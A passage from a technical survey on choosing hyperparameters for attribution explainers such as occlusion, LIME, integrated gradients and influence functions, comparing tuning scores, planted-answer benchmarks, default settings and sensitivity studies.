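The time limit lowered some explainers' scores much more than others'. Occlusion sensitivity covers a small square patch at each position on the screen and records the effect. Its best configuration used a one-pixel patch and scored 6.76, but took 11 seconds. The two-pixel patch that met the limit scored 2.33. The score for LIME with SLIC, one of three segmentation algorithms tested, fell only from 3.99 to 3.86.

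Huber and colleagues report 4,918 parameter combinations over three methods, although their appendix lists ranges for all five. The ranges were very uneven, with ten values for one method and 2,268 combinations for RISE. The team wanted to evaluate the methods on 1,000 game states, but at three seconds per attribution, tuning on all 1,000 states would have taken about 171 days on one machine, so they tuned on ten.

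Their method for choosing the ten states would be useful elsewhere. They took 28 configurations of occlusion sensitivity, which is fast, and ranked them by their scores on all 1,000 states of Pac-Man. Then they ranked the same configurations on each of 22 smaller subsets. Ten subsets were random, and the other 12 came from an algorithm that picks states that matter to the program's strategy but differ from one another. The best subset nearly reproduced the full ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.96 for advantages and 0.95 for q-values. It came from the algorithm with a strict limit on how similar the states could be. With a loose limit, the algorithm did worse than random choice. These correlations are slightly inflated because they come from the best of 22 subsets. They also cover only one explainer and one game, and a subset that ranks patch sizes correctly may not rank LIME's segmentations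 correctly.

Despite the tuning, no explainer did well on all four versions of the score. The patch colour in occlusion sensitivity shows why. Huber and colleagues settled on black through their search and later repeated the evaluation with grey. The table gives the q-value scores, where higher is better.

| Game | Attribution | Black fill | Random fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Occlusion, black patch | 3.08 | 0.54 |
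| | Occlusion, grey patch | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| | Random | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Frostbite | Occlusion, black patch | 5.65 | 0.56 |
| | Occlusion, grey patch | 0.50 | 3.54 |
| | Random | 0.51 | 0.88 |

The patch did well when its colour resembled the fill used in the score (random noise averages out to grey) and otherwise did worse than a random attribution. On Pac-Man, averaging the score over the two fills gives 1.81 for a black patch and 1.65 for a grey one. The averages make the two settings look similar and mediocre, although each is very good with one fill and useless with the other.

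The combined score also hid successes. With a random fill and advantages, grey patches beat random attributions on Frostbite and Space Invaders, but the search did not select them because they did badly with a black fill. The tuned explainers all lost to random attributions on both games, which could be mistaken for a failure of the methods.

Huber and colleagues conclude that researchers have to decide which kind of alteration is meaningful for their application, then choose or search accordingly. This seems right, and it limits the use of a combined score. Averaging two scores makes sense if a user would accept a lower value on one for a higher value on the other, but less so if the scores measure different things, such as the effect of removing an object from the screen and the effect of covering it with noise.

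### Cheaper stand-ins for a score

Sometimes the score that a researcher would like to use is unavailable or takes too much computation. *Ablation Path Saliency* offers a way round the first problem. In this paper, Sagemüller and Verdier (2022) fade an image gradually into a blurred copy of itself. Their explainer searches for the order of fading that keeps the classifier's output high for as long as possible, and the parts that last longest count as the most important. If $x_{\varphi(t)}$ is the partly faded image at time $t$ and $F$ is the classifier's output for the original class, the score of a path is

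$$P = \int_0^1 F(x_{\varphi(t)})\,dt .$$

The explainer smooths its masks with a blur filter whose width the user has to choose. With too little smoothing, the search can find masks that exploit quirks of the classifier, keeping its output high even though the features behind the original classification are gone. Too much smoothing blurs small features together, and in one photograph of a dog the peak of the attribution moved to a corner of the image.

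Several researchers have used the pointing game to choose settings like this. It counts how often the highest-ranked pixel falls on an object that people have marked, but most applications have no such markings. Sagemüller and Verdier suggest looking at the distribution of path scores instead. They do not maximise the path score, because a very high score is a symptom of masks that exploit quirks. In a version of the method that optimises two linked paths, narrow filters produced a separate group of paths with scores above 0.5. On 100 photographs, this group disappeared when the filter width reached 5 pixels. They used the pointing game only as a check, and its score was highest at 7 pixels.

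The rule failed for another version of the method, whose pointing-game score fell steadily as the filter got wider because the smoothing pushed the highest-ranked pixel to the edge of the image. Suppressing the mask near the edges made the rule work again. But Sagemüller and Verdier found the failure by comparing the result with marked objects, which a user of the rule would not have. They present the rule as guidance and accept that the highest path score does not give the best attributions.

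In data attribution, the linear datamodeling score (LDS) is a good score but takes a lot of computation. To compute it, a researcher retrains the model on many random subsets of the training data and records each new model's output for a test example. For each subset, the researcher also adds up the attributions of the training examples in it. LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the outputs, so it directly tests whether the attributions predict the effect of changing the training data. The same retrained models can be used to score every setting of the attribution method, but LDS may need hundreds or thousands of them, and retraining a large model even a few times takes too much computation.

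Wang and colleagues found a substitute for one setting. Influence functions estimate the effect of a training example from gradients, without retraining. The version they analysed gives a training example $z_i$ the attribution

$$\tau_i = -\,g^{\top}(F + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i),$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the model's output for the test example, $\nabla L(z_i)$ is the gradient of the loss on the training example, and $F$ is a matrix that averages products of such loss gradients over the training data. The regularisation value $\lambda$ keeps the inverse from blowing up in directions where the gradients hardly vary. It matters a lot. For one kind of influence function, raising $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS.

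Their substitute uses only the original model:

$$\xi = \frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1\,t_3}}, \qquad t_k = g^{\top}(F + \lambda I)^{-k} F g .$$

$\xi$ lies between 0 and 1. It is low when a few nearly flat directions dominate the inverse, and it approaches 1 as $\lambda$ becomes large relative to the differences between directions. The user computes the average $\xi$ for several values of $\lambda$ and picks the $\lambda$ that brings this average closest to 0.5.

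The theory behind this rule is incomplete. Wang and colleagues prove that a smoothed version of LDS keeps rising with $\lambda$ as long as $\xi$ is smaller than a second quantity. Computing that quantity requires retraining, so they replaced it with 0.5, which they chose because it worked in their experiments. Values of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well. They tested the rule on six combinations of dataset, model and number of dimensions, covering image and music models. The $\lambda$ it selected was generally much better than zero and often close to the best. The rule also worked for TRAK, which the proof does not cover. They compared it with setting $\lambda$ to a fixed quantile of the eigenvalues of $F$, and no single quantile did well in all six combinations.

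This is stronger support than the ablation-path rule has. Wang and colleagues could check their substitute against the measured effects of retraining, while Sagemüller and Verdier had only human markings, which describe the photograph rather than the classifier. Feature attributions have no widely accepted equivalent of retraining on subsets. Anyone who proposes a quick-to-compute score for them therefore has to choose a slower one to check it against, and that choice is subject to the same disagreements that Pahde and colleagues found.

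### Tuning against a planted answer

When researchers plant the correct explanations in the data, they can tune an explainer much as they would tune an ordinary model. They can search for settings on a validation set with known answers, then measure performance on separate test images. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* does this to compare its explainer, PatternLocal, with eight other methods.

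Its main dataset, XAI-TRIS, has 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels with shapes from the game Tetris hidden in noise. In the simplest version, a T near the top left means one class and an L near the bottom right means the other. In a harder version, both shapes appear in every image and the class depends on whether their signs match. In a third, the shapes move and rotate. The pixels of the shapes are the planted answer. A second dataset uses brain scans of healthy adults. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024), a project to build a public benchmark from datasets of this kind, describes adding three to five artificial lesions to each scan. The model has to tell round lesions from irregular ones.

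The tuning score is the earth mover's distance between the attribution and the planted mask. If the attribution were earth spread over the image, this would be the least work (amount moved times distance) needed to reshape it into the mask. For example, if an attribution matches the mask except for a fifth of it that lies 30 pixels away, the work is 0.2 × 30 = 6. Dividing by the longest distance in the image, about 89 pixels, gives a score of 0.07. Unlike a count of overlapping pixels, this score penalises a near miss less than a distant one.

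Each search ran for 200 trials of Bayesian optimisation, with a separate search for every combination of task, signal strength and trained model. A search took 12 to 24 hours on 12 processor cores. Scores stopped improving after 100 to 150 trials, so a larger budget would probably not have helped. But the number of settings open to the search differed from method to method:

| Method | Settings tuned | Which |
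|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 4 | Its own kernel width, regularisation and kernel shape, plus LIME's kernel width |
| LIME | 1 | Kernel width |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | Number of steps; rule for approximating the integral |
| GradientShap | 2 | Number of samples; noise level |
| Plain gradient, DeepLift, guided backprop | 0 | Defaults |
| Sobel and Laplace edge filters | 0 | Defaults |

Both settings tuned for integrated gradients control how exactly it is computed, so the search could not change its reference input, whereas the search for PatternLocal could change the neighbourhood that PatternLocal examined and the shape of its kernel. The two edge filters respond only to sharp changes of brightness in the image and do not use the model, so they show how well an attribution can score without explaining anything about the model.

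PatternLocal clearly came closest to the planted answer on the tasks with paired shapes and those with moving shapes, except when the shapes moved and neighbouring noise pixels were correlated. In that case, the edge filters did as well or better. Tetris shapes have sharp edges, which makes them easy for a filter to find.

On the brain scans, the correct explanation was known, but the ranking of the methods still depended on how the researchers measured the distance from it. Over the whole attribution, integrated gradients had a distance of 0.101 and PatternLocal 0.166, where lower is better. When the researchers counted only regions with an importance above 0.9, PatternLocal improved to 0.102 and integrated gradients worsened to 0.166. They argue that the second comparison is more realistic because people look at the most important regions. But a second score, the share of attribution outside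 the lesions, still favoured integrated gradients at that threshold (0.54 against 0.83), although its results varied widely from scan to scan.

### When the model does not use what was planted

A planted answer describes the data, but the model may use features outside the mask. Suppose the first input is $s + d$ and the second is $d$, where $s$ determines the class and $d$ is unrelated noise. The best model subtracts the second input from the first to recover $s$. The second input is a suppressor variable, which carries no information about the class but helps the model remove noise. The correlated backgrounds in XAI-TRIS contain many suppressor pixels.

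PatternLocal is designed to give suppressors no importance, and the planted mask excludes them. But the model does use them, so they belong in a ground-truth explanation as defined here. The mask instead marks where in the image the evidence about the class lies. A doctor looking for signs of disease may well prefer that, but an engineer checking what a classifier depends on would not. Tuning LIME against the mask penalises it for correctly reporting suppressors, so part of PatternLocal's advantage on those images comes from treating the mask as the correct answer.

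The model may also use only some of the features the researcher planted. In the simplest Tetris task, a model could reach perfect accuracy by checking only whether there is a T at the top left. The planted mask covers both corners, because the absence of an L is as informative as the presence of a T. A correct explanation of this model would highlight only the top left corner, but the earth mover's distance would penalise it because half of the importance would have to move across the image to match the mask. Minimising the distance would therefore favour settings that put importance on a corner the model ignores. Clark and colleagues accept that a model may rely on a subset of the planted features and that this is equally correct. They add a score that measures the share of the attribution falling anywhere inside the mask, so an explanation is not penalised for leaving out planted features.

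A graph benchmark can penalise an explainer for leaving out edges that the network does not need. In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) trained a network on the graphs with planted house shapes that Ying and colleagues used. A house has one top node, two shoulders and two bottom nodes, and the network has to classify each node by its role. They then gave the network only part of the graph and measured the entropy of its prediction, which is lower when the prediction is more certain. For top nodes, the entropy was 1.21 with the whole house and 1.25 with the node alone, so the rest of the house added very little. For shoulder nodes, either the triangle or the square within the house was enough for the right prediction, with entropy about as low as for the full house. An explainer that returned only the triangle would still score lower,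 because the benchmark treats the whole house as the correct explanation.

Himmelhuber and colleagues found another problem in GNNExplainer's setting for the size of the explanation. With six edges, its explanations recovered 65% of the planted edges for top nodes on average, and with 20 edges they recovered 98%. Himmelhuber and colleagues recommend choosing the number of edges by grid search instead of taking it from the planted shape, as Ying and colleagues did, so they support tuning even though they criticise planted answers. The search would need a score that penalises size, since keeping more edges can only increase the share recovered. They would also reject any explanation that does not lead the network to its original prediction when used alone. On the house graphs, 19% of GNNExplainer's explanations failed this test.

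For the mismatch itself, Himmelhuber and colleagues propose testing several candidate shapes on the trained network and using the best as the answer. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* goes further and measures the answer on the model. It builds on artificial pictures of birds with separable parts, such as wings, beak and tail. The importance of part $S_j$ is the drop in the model's output when the part disappears,

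$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j).$$

The training data include birds with missing parts, so the model has seen such pictures before. The background behind a removed part is known exactly, which avoids the usual difficulty of filling a hole in a photograph. Measuring which parts a model relies on also gives a valid answer when the model is poor. For example, the framework's time-series model, which classifies birds from their outlines, has an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of only 0.63.

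Measuring the answer on the model still requires defining influence. For tables of numbers, the framework lowers one feature by one step out of 100 and records the change in the model's output. This is almost the definition of a gradient, so the plain gradient scored 0.98 out of 1 for similarity to the answer. Integrated gradients, which measured influence from a reference input of zero, scored 0.64. Tuning the reference input would probably raise that score by choosing a point just below the actual input, so that the method measured nearly the same small step as the framework. Whether this would make its explanations better depends on whether the user wants to know the effect of such a small change.

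The framework provides a target for tuning, but the researchers ran their nine explainers at fixed settings and did not demonstrate tuning. This makes some results hard to interpret. On the time series, KernelSHAP, a relative of LIME, scored 0.007 for similarity, while RISE scored 0.52. The researchers suggest that KernelSHAP scored poorly because it treats every time point separately, and that a small set of background examples, chosen to save computation, may have lowered its score further. The first would be a weakness of the method as they applied it and the second would be a poor setting, but without tuning, one cannot tell how much each contributed.

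### Whether the settings transfer to real data

Even if an answer describes the model correctly, some settings tuned on artificial data cannot be used unchanged elsewhere because their units depend on the data. In the version of LIME used in the PatternLocal experiments, the distance $D$ in the weight $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$ is the number of segments switched off. With 10 segments, a copy with half of them off has $D = 5$, and a kernel width of 5 gives it a weight of 0.37. With 100 segments, a copy with half of them off has $D = 50$, and the same width gives it a weight of practically zero. For the larger brain scans, the researchers had to raise the upper limit of their search for the kernel width. Expressing the width as a fraction of the number of segments would remove this particular problem.

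Differences in the models and the data would remain. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* repeats the search for the best settings for each task and signal strength, since every artificial image comes with a mask. If the same settings are best across these variations, they may well work on real images too, but there is little reason to expect this if they change when only the amount of noise changes. A researcher could test whether settings transfer by tuning on one planted dataset and measuring how much worse those settings perform on another than settings tuned on it directly. The PatternLocal experiments do not include this test. Wang and colleagues' results for data attribution are discouraging, because the best stage of training at which to compute attributions for one model and dataset gave poor results for another.

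Planting answers in real data, such as artificial lesions in real scans, narrows the gap because the explainer has to deal with real anatomy. But the model has to be trained on the altered data to learn to use the lesions, so it is a different model from the one the user wants to explain. White patches on a scan are also easier to describe than the faint, scattered signs that a model for real disease might use. The paper on the synthetic framework acknowledges a similar limit and describes such benchmarks as a complement to evaluation in real applications, not a replacement for it.

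Exactness settings should transfer best, because a user can check on the real data whether the attributions have stopped changing. For question settings, planted answers give better grounds for rejecting a value than for choosing one. If LIME with a certain kernel width misses a bright lesion that the model demonstrably uses, a user has good reason to distrust that width on similar scans. Finding the lesion with another width is only weak evidence that LIME with that width will reveal what a model has learned about a real disease.

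## The case for defaults, or for setting values by reasoning

The scores in the previous section often favoured different settings for the same explainer. Tětková and colleagues think the lack of a single measure of quality rules out automatic tuning. If so, researchers might as well leave explainers at their published values. The developers fixed those values before the comparison began, so nobody could have picked them to suit its outcome. Using published values also avoids the computation needed for tuning and makes an experiment easier to repeat. Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024) kept the default settings of most of the predictive models in their *BEExAI* benchmark to make their experiments easier to repeat.

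Tětková and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and report that published explainer settings do not work on images unlike those in the original papers. For LIME, they tried many ways of segmenting the barley grains and chose one that consistently cut each grain into several pieces. They also ran LRP with three established sets of rules. When they ranked 14 explanations of the classifier for damaged husks, LRP with one of these sets came first and LRP with another came 13th. Anyone who wanted to use the default for LRP would first have to decide which set to treat as the default.

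Another option is to work out a value from what the user wants to know, or from the model itself.

### Choosing a neighbourhood to suit the purpose

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* gives a mathematical argument for starting from the user's purpose. It shows that eight common explainers solve the same problem. Each one takes a class $\mathcal{G}$ of simple functions and finds the member that best imitates the model $f$ around the input $x_0$:

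$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi).$$

Here $\xi$ is random noise that alters the input, $\mathcal{Z}$ is the distribution of that noise, and $\ell$ measures how far $g$ is from $f$ on the altered input. All eight explainers use a linear $g$, whose coefficients are the attribution. They differ only in the neighbourhood $\mathcal{Z}$ and the loss $\ell$. The table shows six of them.

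| Explainer | How it alters the input | What $g$ has to match |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Adds Gaussian noise | The model's gradients |
| Plain gradient | Adds Gaussian noise of vanishing width | The model's gradients |
| Integrated gradients, with a zero reference input | Multiplies the whole input by a random number from 0 to 1 | The model's gradients |
| LIME | Switches off random subsets of features, with more weight on small changes | The model's outputs |
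| KernelSHAP | Switches off random subsets, with weights from Shapley's formula | The model's outputs |
| Occlusion | Removes one feature at a time | The model's outputs |

The earlier function, which equals $x$ up to 1 and then stays at 1, shows why the neighbourhood matters. Suppose the inputs run from 0 to 2 and the input to explain is 2. A line fitted only between 1 and 2 is flat and matches the function exactly there, but it is off by 1 at 0. The line with the smallest worst-case error over the whole range is $0.5x + 0.25$. It is never off by more than 0.25, but it is off by that much at the input being explained. The feature's slope is 0 in the first line and 0.5 in the second.

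The paper proves a general version, which it calls a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any function in $\mathcal{G}$ can achieve over all inputs, which is 0.25 in the example. Every explanation, however accurate in its own neighbourhood, has an error of at least $d$ in some other neighbourhood. The exception is a model that is itself in $\mathcal{G}$, such as a linear model explained by a linear function, because then $d = 0$. For any other model, the best explanation is only defined relative to a neighbourhood.

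This partly answers the objection that tuning has no valid target. Once the user has fixed the neighbourhood and the loss, they can tune for how well $g$ predicts the model's output on altered inputs that were not used to fit $g$. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* recommends splitting the altered inputs into training, validation and test sets for this purpose, and notes that implementations of LIME do not seem to do so.

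The theorem gives less support to tuning against an off-the-shelf faithfulness score, because such a score has a neighbourhood built in. In one experiment, a neural network predicted life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. The researchers altered the features that each explainer ranked lowest, which should hardly affect the output. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. Huber and colleagues saw a similar effect with black and grey patches. Whoever designs the score therefore chooses the neighbourhood, perhaps unintentionally, and that choice affects which explainers score well.

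It seems better for users to choose the method and its settings to fit their question. For example, when a model approves loans, an applicant might want to know whether slightly lower debts would help. That question is about small changes, so SmoothGrad suits it, with noise no wider than a realistic change in debt. An auditor might want to know what the model would do without the applicant's postcode. That question is about removing a feature, so occlusion or LIME suits it.

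But this kind of reasoning rarely produces a specific number. The paper advises picking the neighbourhood "most suitable in the given context", and two sensible people could choose different noise levels for the applicant's question, such as 5% and 15%. Its framework also leaves out several popular explainers, including guided backprop and DeepLIFT, so their users have no neighbourhood to reason about.

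### Calculating the number of steps

A calculation is enough to choose some exactness settings. The clearest case is the sum check for integrated gradients described earlier.

Let $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2^2$, with input (1, 2) and reference input (0, 0). $F$ is 4 at the input and 0 at the reference, so the attributions should add up to 4. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path, the two features contribute $4\alpha^2$ and $8\alpha^2$. The computer averages these contributions over a finite number of points. The table shows the results with points at the end of each step, then with points at the midpoints.

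| Steps | First feature | Second feature | Sum | Distance from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.76 | 3.52 | 5.28 | 32% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.08 | 4.62 | 16% |
| 20 | 1.44 | 2.87 | 4.31 | 8% |
| 40 | 1.38 | 2.77 | 4.15 | 4% |
| 5, at midpoints | 1.32 | 2.64 | 3.96 | 1% |

A user who wants the sum to be within 5% keeps doubling the steps and stops at 40. The user does not need to know the exact attributions, which are 1.33 and 2.67. Moving the points to the midpoints helps far more than adding steps. The PatternLocal experiments used a full search to set the number of steps and the rule for placing the points, but a loop like this could have set both.

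LIME and SmoothGrad have no fixed total to check against, so their users have to repeat the explanation with different random draws and see whether the results agree.

### Reading settings off the model

Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, compute explainer settings from a number that the model already contains. One of their models is the support vector machine (SVM), which classifies an input by its distance $D$ from stored training examples. The influence of each example fades as $\exp(-\gamma D^2)$. With a large $\gamma$, only close examples count and the boundary between the classes can bend sharply. (This $\gamma$ belongs to the model and is unrelated to the $\gamma$ of LRP.)

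They rewrite the SVM as a small neural network with the same decision boundary, which makes it possible to apply LRP. The explanation adds up contributions from pairs of stored examples, one from each class. If there is just one pair, $u^+$ and $u^-$, with midpoint $m$, the attribution of feature $k$ is

$$a_k = (x_k - \eta\, m_k)\cdot 2\,(u^+_k - u^-_k),$$

where $\eta$ is an explainer setting between 0 and 1. Suppose $u^+ = (0.2, 1.05)$ and $u^- = (0, 0.95)$, so the midpoint is (0.1, 1), and the input is at $u^+$. With $\eta = 0$, the attributions are 0.08 and 0.21, and the second feature matters more. With $\eta = 1$, they are 0.04 and 0.01, and the first matters more. The first calculation compares the input with the average of the data, where every feature is zero, and the second compares it with the midpoint between the two classes. So $\eta$ is a question setting.

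Bley and colleagues set it with the rule

$$\eta = 0.4\log_{10}\gamma + 0.4,$$

cut off at 0 and 1, after scaling the data so that the median distance between examples is 1. This gives 0 for $\gamma = 0.1$, 0.4 for $\gamma = 1$ and 0.8 for $\gamma = 10$. Another setting, which controls how far the explanation concentrates on the most influential pairs, is simply equal to $\gamma$.

The rule sounds reasonable because a nearly linear model behaves in much the same way everywhere, so a local comparison adds little, while a sharply curved model needs one. But Bley and colleagues based the rule on experiments rather than on this argument. They generated 130 artificial datasets, found the best $\gamma$ for each, and picked five datasets for every value of $\gamma$. They then tried a range of explainer settings on 100 test points per dataset, scored the settings by removing features in order of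 importance, and fitted the rule to the best results. For k-nearest-neighbours classifiers, they found no strong relation between $\eta$ and the number of neighbours $k$, so they fixed $\eta$ at 0.8.

The rule summarizes a search, but it is still useful because the next user doesn't have to repeat that search, and Bley and colleagues applied it unchanged to models of wine quality and of molecules. With these settings, the explainer came first or second for the SVM on eight of 11 real datasets. However, the comparison methods were limited to small, fixed amounts of computation. Integrated gradients used only ten steps, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues found necessary. To learn how much performance the rule sacrifices, if any, one would have to compare it with a fresh search for $\eta$ on each dataset.

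### How defaults fare on other networks

In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) tested default settings on networks the settings were not made for. They explained 12 image classifiers: five with ordinary training, five "robust" versions trained on images altered to fool them, and two trained on a mixture of ordinary and altered images. For four explainers, the researchers ran a separate grid search on every network, using 250 images kept out of the main evaluation.

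Two of the four explainers are new here. Meaningful perturbation optimises a small blurred mask to lower the model's output as much as possible, and extremal perturbation averages several such masks of fixed sizes. The table lists the best-scoring values for the ordinary and robust networks.

| Setting | Default | Five ordinary networks | Five robust networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful perturbation: steps | 500 | 500 on four, 400 on one | 10 on all five |
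| RISE: mask size | 7 | 7 on four, 6 on one | 3 or 4 |
| RISE: number of masks | 8,000 | 8,000 on four, 7,000 on one | 4,000–8,000 |
| LIME: segments | 50 | 40 or 50 | 20, 40 or 50 |
| Extremal perturbation: mask areas | 2.5%, 5%, 10%, 20% | Default on four | Default on four |

With each explainer on each network counted as one case, the defaults won in 14 of 20 cases on the ordinary networks but only 5 of 20 on the robust ones. Nourelahi and colleagues attribute this to earlier researchers having tuned the defaults on ordinary networks. Defaults tuned this way work well when the new model resembles the old one. A new search changed nothing on ordinary ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 networks.

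Some of the smaller differences, such as 7,000 masks instead of 8,000, could be noise from a sample of 250 images. The drop from 500 steps to 10 on all five robust networks is much harder to dismiss. It is also odd, because more steps should bring the mask closer to the method's optimum. If stopping early gives better results, the method's objective probably doesn't match the researchers' measure of performance. The number of steps then acts as a question setting, and it would be bad advice to run the method until it converges.

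Meaningful perturbation still had the worst average rank of eight explainers after tuning, but the search varied only its number of steps and left its learning rate and two penalties at their defaults. Grad-CAM, which weights the last convolutional layer's feature maps by their gradients, tied for the best average rank without any tuning. Nourelahi and colleagues recommend methods of this family partly because they have fewer settings to tune.

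### Defaults that are too small

The default for an exactness setting is a compromise between precision and computing time, and it can be a poor one. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) tested this in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*. They used sets of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, with 20 networks for news texts and between 51 and 100 for each of three tables of numbers. They explained every input ten times and measured the average distance between the ten attributions.

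Captum, a widely used library of explainers, runs KernelSHAP with 25 samples by default. On a breast cancer dataset, the average distance between repeated runs was about 83,000 with 25 samples, 0.45 with 50 and 0.21 with 125. On radar data, it was about 102,000 with 25, 1,810 with 50 and 0.20 with 75.

Some of this was predictable from the number of features. KernelSHAP fits a linear model, and an ordinary linear fit needs at least as many samples as coefficients. The breast cancer data have 30 features and the radar data 34, so 25 samples are too few. On a dataset of beans with 16 features, 25 samples gave a distance of only 0.61. But the number of features is only a lower limit. The news texts averaged 43 words, and runs with 100 samples still disagreed widely.

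LIME, with a Captum default of 50 samples, never failed this badly. Müller and colleagues counted LIME as settled on a network when the next larger sample count no longer improved agreement by a factor of two. By that criterion, it had settled at 50 samples for 96 of the 99 bean classifiers but only one of the 20 news classifiers. But LIME's published averages never improve by a factor of two in a single step, even at the smallest sample counts, so I would trust the distances more than the numbers of settled classifiers.

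Müller and colleagues conclude that users should tune these settings for each model, since networks that differed only in their starting weights needed different numbers of samples. They also suggest that libraries could offer either no default or a very large one. For the rest of their experiments, they used the same high values everywhere: 300 samples for LIME and KernelSHAP, 100 for SmoothGrad and 200 steps for integrated gradients. Sharing high values across models seems more practical, because a value high enough for the most demanding model is also high enough for the others, and tuning per model mainly saves computing time. But agreement between runs does not make an attribution correct, since LIME with an unsuitable kernel width can give the same unhelpful answer every time.

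### What the large benchmarks do

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, compared 17 explainers on 20 scores in a benchmark called LATEC. They adjusted the explainers by eye on five examples per dataset to avoid biasing the scores. Their main text describes tuning for each dataset, but the appendix describes using one group of settings for each type of data (images, volumes and point clouds) because the values transferred well. Tuning by eye keeps the scores out of the process, but it reintroduces the preference for reasonable-looking attributions that Huber and colleagues object to.

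The resulting values are very different from those used elsewhere:

| | LIME samples | KernelSHAP samples | Integrated gradients steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum defaults | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Nourelahi and colleagues | 1,000 | Not used | 50 |
| Müller and colleagues | 300 | 300 | 200 |
| Klein and colleagues | 10 | 10 | 30 |

Klein and colleagues applied LIME to images with ten samples, using patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which makes 196 patches in a 224 × 224 image. They fitted a lasso regression, which can generally give nonzero weights to no more features than it has samples, so at most about ten of the 196 patches could receive any attribution. Among 14 explainers on convolutional image classifiers, LIME came last and KernelSHAP second to last for both faithfulness and robustness. The small number of samples may partly explain this, although LIME tied for second place in faithfulness on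 point clouds with the same number.

Klein and colleagues checked whether their settings mattered by trying three combinations for each of three methods: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and expected gradients, a relative of integrated gradients that averages over many reference inputs. Most scores did not change significantly, but the noise level in expected gradients affected the scores for robustness and complexity. These results are somewhat reassuring for those three methods, but the check did not cover LIME or KernelSHAP, where a small sample is more likely to do harm.

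Sithakoul and colleagues take most of their explainers from Captum and compare them on more than 50 tabular datasets. Their main text gives the predictive network's settings, including the dropout rate, but not the sample counts for LIME or KernelSHAP. Those counts matter for interpreting the results because some of the datasets have more than 300 features.

Even the same default can mean different things for different datasets. LATEC uses a reference input of 0 for integrated gradients throughout. Its retina scans go into the network without normalisation, so 0 is black. Its aerial photographs first have an average colour subtracted, so 0 is a mid-grey. Integrated gradients therefore compares the scans with a black image and the photographs with a grey one.

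*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) can be used to test such choices. The benchmark pairs artificial data with networks built by hand, so the correct attributions are known in many of the tests. One test covers features for which zero is meaningful, such as a heart rate of 0 in a model that predicts heart disease. With a reference input of 0, integrated gradients assigns no attribution to that heart rate, just as it assigns none to white snow when the reference image is white. A user who considered what a normal patient looks like would choose a reference nearer 70 beats per minute, and the heart rate of 0 could then receive attribution.

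## The case for reporting results over the whole range of settings

Reasoning about a setting often leaves several defensible values, such as the noise levels of 5% and 15% for the loan applicant. Some researchers conclude that nobody should pick just one. If nobody can show that a setting is correct, the variation in results across reasonable settings is itself a finding, and a paper that reports one configuration omits it. Publishing the chosen values, as *DocXEval* (2026) does for its metric settings, helps others repeat the experiment but doesn't show whether another value would have reversed the result.

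Psychologists call the alternative a multiverse analysis, which repeats a study's analysis under every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) proposes doing this for hyperparameters. *SAM* proposes using an explainer's sensitivity to its settings as an evaluation metric, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a later review of evaluation methods, also lists it as a metric.

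### How much the attributions change

*SAM* was the first systematic study of explainers' sensitivity to their settings. It covered five explainers with settings (SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME and meaningful perturbation) and two without (the plain gradient and gradient times input). The researchers used GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and a robust version of each. They explained 1,735 ImageNet images that all four networks classified correctly, changing one setting at a time.

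The table shows results for ResNet-50. Similarity is 1 when two attributions are identical. The number after ± is the standard deviation of each image's score across settings, averaged over the images.

| Setting varied | Values | Similarity, ordinary network | Similarity, robust network | Insertion score, ordinary | Localisation error, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME: random seed | Five seeds | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.30 ± 0.16 |
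| Meaningful perturbation: random seed | Five seeds | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 0.27 ± 0.19 |
| SmoothGrad: samples | 50–800 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.26 ± 0.11 |
| Occlusion: patch width | 5–53 pixels | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.48 ± 0.15 | 0.42 ± 0.28 |
| Occlusion: patch width | 52–54 pixels | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.60 ± 0.02 | 0.46 ± 0.12 |

On the ordinary network, LIME's attributions changed the most, although only the random seed differed. Changing the occlusion patch by one pixel left the attributions almost identical, but the localisation error still varied by about a quarter of its mean.

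Across the four networks, scores varied 2.4 times less on average for the robust ones. Robust training did not consistently reduce the variation for LIME or occlusion, perhaps because it protects a network against small changes to pixels but not missing patches. Meaningful perturbation settled within about ten steps on the robust networks but kept fluctuating on the ordinary ones. This helps explain why the grid search by Nourelahi and colleagues selected ten steps for robust networks, but not why more steps scored worse.

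### Why dataset averages conceal it

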